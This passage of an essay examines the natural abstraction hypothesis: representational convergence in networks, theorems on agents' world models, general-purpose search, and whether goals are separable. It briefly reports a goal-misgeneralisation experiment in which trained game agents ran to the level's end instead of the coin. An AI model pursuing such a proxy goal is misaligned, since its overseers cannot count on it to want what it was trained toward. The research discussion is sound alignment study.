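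Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network looked messy only because they had examined it in the wrong units. A defender of natural abstractions might suspect this, and Wentworth says the same of polysemantic neurons. They looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one did not.

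They think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on the symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the network to the finished picture from the start, so the network never needed to learn symmetry separately. This agrees with the earlier objection that a theory of what networks contain must take account of the path of training.

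The skull is an extreme case, though, because the network only had to reproduce one picture and could treat the two halves separately without losing accuracy. The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had more than one procedure for adding. GPT-4 got both right. That doesn't prove its procedures had merged, since the trained skull network also gets every pixel right.

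Lehman and Stanley (2026) showed in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that such differences can affect what happens when a network continues to learn. They used the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. In a network they built by hand, one weight sets the slope on both sides. They trained this network and ordinary trained ones on only the right half of the graph, alternating repeatedly between a slightly different slope and the original one. The hand-built network preserved the left half much better, though less well when the new slope was too far from the old one.

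However, even networks with simple, well-organised structures may make different predictions. Between −1 and 1, the V is identical to part of a triangle wave, a zigzag that repeats for ever. A network built around either pattern would fit the data perfectly and have a simple structure, but at x = 1.5 the V gives 1.5 and the triangle wave gives 0.5. A preference for simple, well-organised models would therefore not always single out one of them.

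### Whether broader tasks remove the differences

Defenders of convergence can reply that these examples are too narrow. A network that draws one skull can treat each half separately, but one that had to draw every kind of face would avoid much duplication by learning symmetry once. Huh and colleagues similarly argue that each additional task rules out some representations. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions, to see whether a unified representation appears, but they left the experiment for future work.

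A large dataset can still be too narrow to require a network to learn a general law. The 10 million solar systems used by Vafa and colleagues differed in their details, but in all of them planets followed ellipses around a sun, so a network could predict the orbits without a general law of force. Adding systems with two suns, or with planets that noticeably attract each other, would have made this shortcut less useful.

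Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, came closer to a direct test. They trained many networks with different random starting weights on one or more physical systems and compared the theories the networks learned. For each system, a network learned a function S of position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all the systems, combined S and its derivatives to predict the acceleration. This layer could use 172 terms, so it could express many different theories.

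Physicists themselves have more than one theory of the same motion. For a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v, and suitable units, they can start from either of two functions:

Hamiltonian: H = ½v² + ½x²

Lagrangian: L = ½v² − ½x²

H is the total energy, and L is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the spring. Each function has its own rule for deriving the motion, and both rules give an acceleration of −x.

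A network trained only on the spring predicted its motion accurately but used 42 significant terms when one would have been enough. As Fu and colleagues added more systems, the networks' theories tended to become more similar. They resembled the Hamiltonian description at first, then moved towards the Lagrangian one as the systems became more complicated. This supports the defenders' reply, but only partly, because the networks sometimes split into groups with different theories.

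The researchers had also limited the possible theories by choosing the 172 terms, which they based on the mathematics that Hamiltonians and Lagrangians share. The inputs may have favoured the Lagrangian description, because the networks received positions and velocities, which a Lagrangian uses directly. A Hamiltonian uses momentum, which in complicated systems can be hard to calculate from velocity. Networks that received momentum instead of velocity might have learned the Hamiltonian description.

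Greater capacity may help as well. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to sort points on a plane into categories. The wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations. In the orbit experiments, however, extra capacity made the network less likely to find Newton's law, because a longer memory allowed it to fit ellipses instead. Stronger pressure to predict well also favoured the ellipses, which gave better long-range forecasts. A compact theory would therefore have to include the range of tasks and the limits on the learner, and couldn't assume that more pressure always leads to the model a physicist would choose.

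## Whether a theory of concepts would also explain planning and goals

Two minds could share every concept but search for plans in different ways and want different things. The last step from shared abstractions to a compact theory of cognition therefore needs its own argument. Several theorems published since 2024 provide part of that argument. They concern agents that act, unlike the networks that only predicted orbits, and establish what an agent must have learned about its world to act well.

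### Learning causes from changed circumstances

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that still make good decisions after their environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so judging their risks well requires knowing how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who knows how such an agent's decisions are scored could work out the causal structure of its environment from those decisions alone.

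Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly saying whether a greenhouse is warm or cold without looking. The agent knows that when someone switches the heater on, the greenhouse is warm 80% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent that the heater is on but that, with probability 1 − q, someone has made the greenhouse cold anyway. The chance that it is warm is now 0.8q, so a perfect agent says "warm" only if 0.8q is above 0.5, which means q is above 0.625. The observer varies q to find this switching point, then divides 0.5 by it to get 0.8.

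The observer then switches the heater off, and the agent says "cold". The observer tells the agent that, with probability 1 − q, someone has made the greenhouse warm anyway. The agent now says "cold" only if q is above about 0.714. Dividing 0.5 by 0.714 gives about 0.7, so with the heater off the greenhouse is cold 70% of the time and warm only 30%. The heater must therefore affect the temperature. If it gave off no heat and merely came on when the greenhouse was warm, switching it on or off by hand would make no difference to the temperature.

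Agents don't have to be perfect for this to work. If an agent's expected score is up to 0.02 below the best possible, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.6125 and q = 0.6375, and the observer would get a figure between about 0.78 and 0.82. When the shortfall is small, the error grows in proportion to it, though the observer may miss weak causal links.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with a very wide range of changes to every variable that affects its score, including variables it can't see. Its decision must not affect those variables, which rules out tasks like steering a car. However, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* extends the result to decisions that do affect them (cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, 2026).

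### World models from goals with many steps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. A common reply cites a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which supposedly proves that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But the theorem's definition of a model is so broad that it includes a rule for taking the same action in every state.

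Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

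Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices, an observer can calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 if δ is 0, and at most 0.20 if δ is 0.9. If the goals extend to 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.065 even when δ is 0.9. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

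The proof relies on goals that offer a choice. Imagine a robot with a lever that opens a door 70% of the time. Its goal is to pull the lever ten times and get either at most r openings or more than r, and its first move has to show which it is aiming for. The chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the robot should aim for more than r when r is 6 and at most r when r is 7. An observer who sees it switch between those two values can infer that the lever opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls, the range would narrow to about 69.4% to 70.4%. A less capable robot might switch in the wrong place, but not where one option is far more likely to succeed than the other.

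Agents that care only about the next step don't need a predictive model of their environment. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 20%, the agent only needs to know which lever is better. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent need not limit what the individual probabilities could be.

They also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

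These results give less support to a compact theory than the title *General agents contain world models* suggests. The recovered model describes the environment using states the researchers chose, so the theorem can't predict which summaries a mind will form when the full state is too large to track, as in a gas. It also doesn't determine the model's form. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, even though inspecting it would reveal nothing like a simulation of the world. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one.

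### Random choices, memory and untested distinctions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. For the latter, δ must be below one half. In the lever test, a robot that chose by tossing a coin would succeed half the time whatever p was. Since no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-tosser would meet the standard for δ = 0.5 while knowing nothing about the lever.

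*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to perform well only on average. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. Suppose the better bet wins 80% of the time and the worse bet wins 20%. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which is a relative shortfall of 0.75w from the best possible 0.8. An agent whose average shortfall on such bets is at most 3% therefore makes the worse bet at most 4% of the time.

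The same arithmetic shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose it can reach two identical-looking corridors by different routes, and the better bet in one corridor is the worse bet in the other. An agent that doesn't remember its route must bet the same way in both, so its average shortfall is at least 37.5%. An agent can do better only if its internal state distinguishes the routes.

Nayebi describes these results as selection theorems, Wentworth's term for general facts about what selection pressure produces. One of them comes close to the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis. If two agents approach perfect performance on the same bets, and neither remembers any distinction that the bets don't require, their memory states match except for their labels. The bets determine what the agents have in common. Harwood's two players scored the same board differently, so they faced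 different tests and would remember different things.

Bets also leave some of an agent's beliefs undetermined. An agent that thinks an event has a 60% chance and one that thinks it has a 90% chance will both bet on it. To tell them apart, an observer has to offer a series of lotteries with known odds and see when each agent prefers the lottery. Nayebi emphasises that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly derives only a partial world model from competence across a range of tasks. A theory that predicts what an agent knows would therefore need a description of the agent's tasks as well as its environment.

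### General-purpose search

An agent with a good model still has to find a plan. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that capable systems will tend to do this in a similar way, using general-purpose search. He uses this term for a process that accepts any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it, as a route-finding program accepts any start and destination. It can also use itself to solve smaller problems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route to Sacramento.

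Splitting a planning problem saves a lot of work. With 20 steps and five options at each, there are about 95 trillion possible plans. Three suitable subgoals divide the problem into four problems of five steps each, which have 12,500 possibilities in total.

Wentworth gave two reasons to expect training to produce general-purpose search. Training on varied tasks favours methods that work for many goals. Training also favours simple solutions, because more settings of the weights produce them, and one search procedure is simpler than a separate plan for every goal. He expects the procedure to sketch a rough solution first and then treat each part of the sketch as a smaller problem, rather than generate plans at random and test them, which would take too much computation.

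A planner needs heuristics to choose good subgoals. Wentworth argued that many of these heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. For example, someone who knows where a city's bridges are can plan almost any journey across its river. He suggested that natural abstractions might be such heuristics. If so, planning would consist of a short search procedure and a large body of knowledge that the environment determines, and a theory of concepts would cover much of planning. This proposal is more specific than Ruthenis's idea that planning reverses the functions the environment computes.

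The argument for search is weaker for systems with a narrow range of goals, because a few special rules may be simpler than a search procedure and need less computation each time. Search is also hard to define. The online post *Searching for Search* points out that people have some clear examples of search but no good account of the wider class, and very little idea which algorithms networks will learn. A definition that covers everything people do when they solve problems might be too broad to predict a network's internal structure.

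### What trained networks do

Some networks learn to plan without a built-in planner. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read from its internal activity where it would later move and push boxes, and they could change its behaviour by altering that activity. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found signs of look-ahead in a strong chess network. In positions with a clear best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with about 92% accuracy.

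Other studies have found large collections of special rules. Li and colleagues described an Othello network in 2022 that represents the board internally. Richens and Everitt note that altering this representation changes the moves the network predicts, even when the altered board is unlike any in its training data. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 online analysis, found evidence that an Othello network works out the board with many separate rules, each for a small area. Also in 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models do arithmetic by combining many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range.

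The two kinds of finding are compatible, because a network can represent the right variable but calculate it in a messy way, and search itself needs heuristics. Some people expect networks to gradually rely more on search as their tasks become too varied for fixed rules. The studies can't establish whether this happens, because they cover only a few tasks and use models much weaker than today's best. Othello prediction and arithmetic also don't require planning, so they provide only indirect evidence about how networks plan. For a compact theory, the most important open question is whether researchers could derive the special rules from the environment or would have to catalogue them for each network.

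### Why a shared model leaves goals open

Richens and colleagues treat an agent's goal, world model and behaviour as separate things. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model. Inverse reinforcement learning, an established method, infers a goal from behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues inferred a model from behaviour and goals. Their method takes goals as an input, so it can't explain where an agent's goals come from.

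Richens and Everitt also proved that someone with an accurate causal model could find the best decision for any scoring rule that depends on the variables in the model. A doctor and a poisoner, for instance, could use the same knowledge of how a drug works. Even three yes-or-no concepts allow many possible goals, because they describe eight situations that can be ranked from best to worst in 40,320 ways. Shared concepts can therefore be used to state goals, but they don't determine which goal an agent has. Resources such as energy are a partial exception because they are useful for almost any goal.

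Although rewards are part of the environment a system learns in, they may not be enough to predict its goals, because more than one goal can fit the same rewards. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. "The coin" and "the end of the level" are both reasonable concepts, and pursuing either one earned full reward in training. A theory of concepts could predict that the agents would be able to represent both, but predicting which one they would pursue would require something more.

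Selection for good performance may not even determine what form goals take. According to results called coherence theorems, a system acts as if it were maximising a single measure of value if nobody can make a guaranteed profit by trading with it. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explained that financial markets are a counterexample, because their preferences can depend on their history.

Suppose a market's traders hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares in total. Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple, and Bob keeps three quarters of his in Google. If they are equally rich, an Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with five sixths of the wealth, an Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases but the relative prices differ, so no single ranking of those holdings describes the market's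 preferences. The coherence theorems assume that preferences don't depend on history in this way.

### Whether goals are a separate part of a mind

Wentworth's plan for alignment depends partly on goals being separable from the rest of a mind. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he proposed "Retarget the Search", which means finding a suitable concept inside an AI system and making it the target of the system's search. If this is possible, a theory could explain concepts and search while treating the goal as an adjustable setting.

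A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that a person's values are spread across habits, principles, drives, and an understanding of what things are for, and that minds have no single place where their goal is written. The commenter imagined a person living alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small change to their brain could make them spend much of that time on one particular problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were working on it. Removing the ability to ask such questions would probably ruin their mathematics too, because solving a hard problem depends on noticing which questions are worth asking.

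Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having a different goal and plan for it nearly as well as for their own, and that anyone who solves problems by breaking them into parts constantly changes targets. The first commenter agreed that people can do this for about ten minutes, but not for decades, though they became somewhat more optimistic after thinking about the island for a few hours.

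Both commenters were relying on intuitions about people, and an AI system could be built differently. The theorems of Richens and colleagues assume an agent that accepts any goal, so they don't show whether capable systems will do so. But the disagreement suggests that a theory could explain how a mind solves its current problem without explaining what it will choose to work on over many years.

### Love, humour and human values

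A commenter in the same discussion accepted that natural abstractions exist but objected that the environment does not determine all the important concepts, because some depend on how a particular mind is built. "Love" and "humour", and probably "consciousness", may be natural for people but less natural for an AI system. The commenter added that people's values will change as they learn and reflect, and that how those values change also depends on the human mind.

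An AI that predicts people's behaviour well would presumably need some concept of humour. Someone who never finds anything funny can still learn which jokes make an audience laugh. But predicting what people would find funny in a completely new situation might require a detailed model of the human mind. What people find funny would then be a fact about the world that every good predictor could discover, but the concept of humour would have no short description. Methanol's freezing point raised the same difficulty for concepts outside the mind.

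Wentworth had proposed a more general account of human values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argued that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models of the world. Most people don't just want certain sensations, and they have no opinion about the positions of individual atoms. They want a friend to be happy or a forest to survive, including when they will never find out. In symbols, a person chooses the action a that maximises

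Σ P(z | a) u(z)

where z stands for the values of the latent variables, such as the friend's happiness, and u(z) measures how much the person values that outcome.

A theory of concepts could help show whether another mind could work out what the person cares about. If the friend's happiness is a natural latent, this is possible in principle, because any other model that fully explains the same observations also determines that variable. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee. Some of the variables may not correspond to anything, as when someone wants to please the ghost of an ancestor. Even a perfect theory of z would not specify the function u, which represents what the person wants.

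### New concepts

People also form new concepts, and the theorems about agents don't describe how. Richens and colleagues start with a fixed list of states, and Nayebi starts with a fixed set of possible actions and observations. Their results can show that an agent must distinguish two situations, but not how an agent comes up with a distinction that nobody has listed.

Nayebi's results suggest when an agent would need a new concept. If the right choice in a new task depends on a difference the agent has ignored, the agent can't do well until it represents that difference. Jaynes's experimenters, for example, had no reason to tell their two kinds of argon apart until whifnium was discovered. A theory might therefore predict new concepts from new tasks and instruments. But people choose many of their own tasks, and build instruments to answer questions that interest them. A theory would have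 to predict what people will want to know before it could predict which concepts they will form next.
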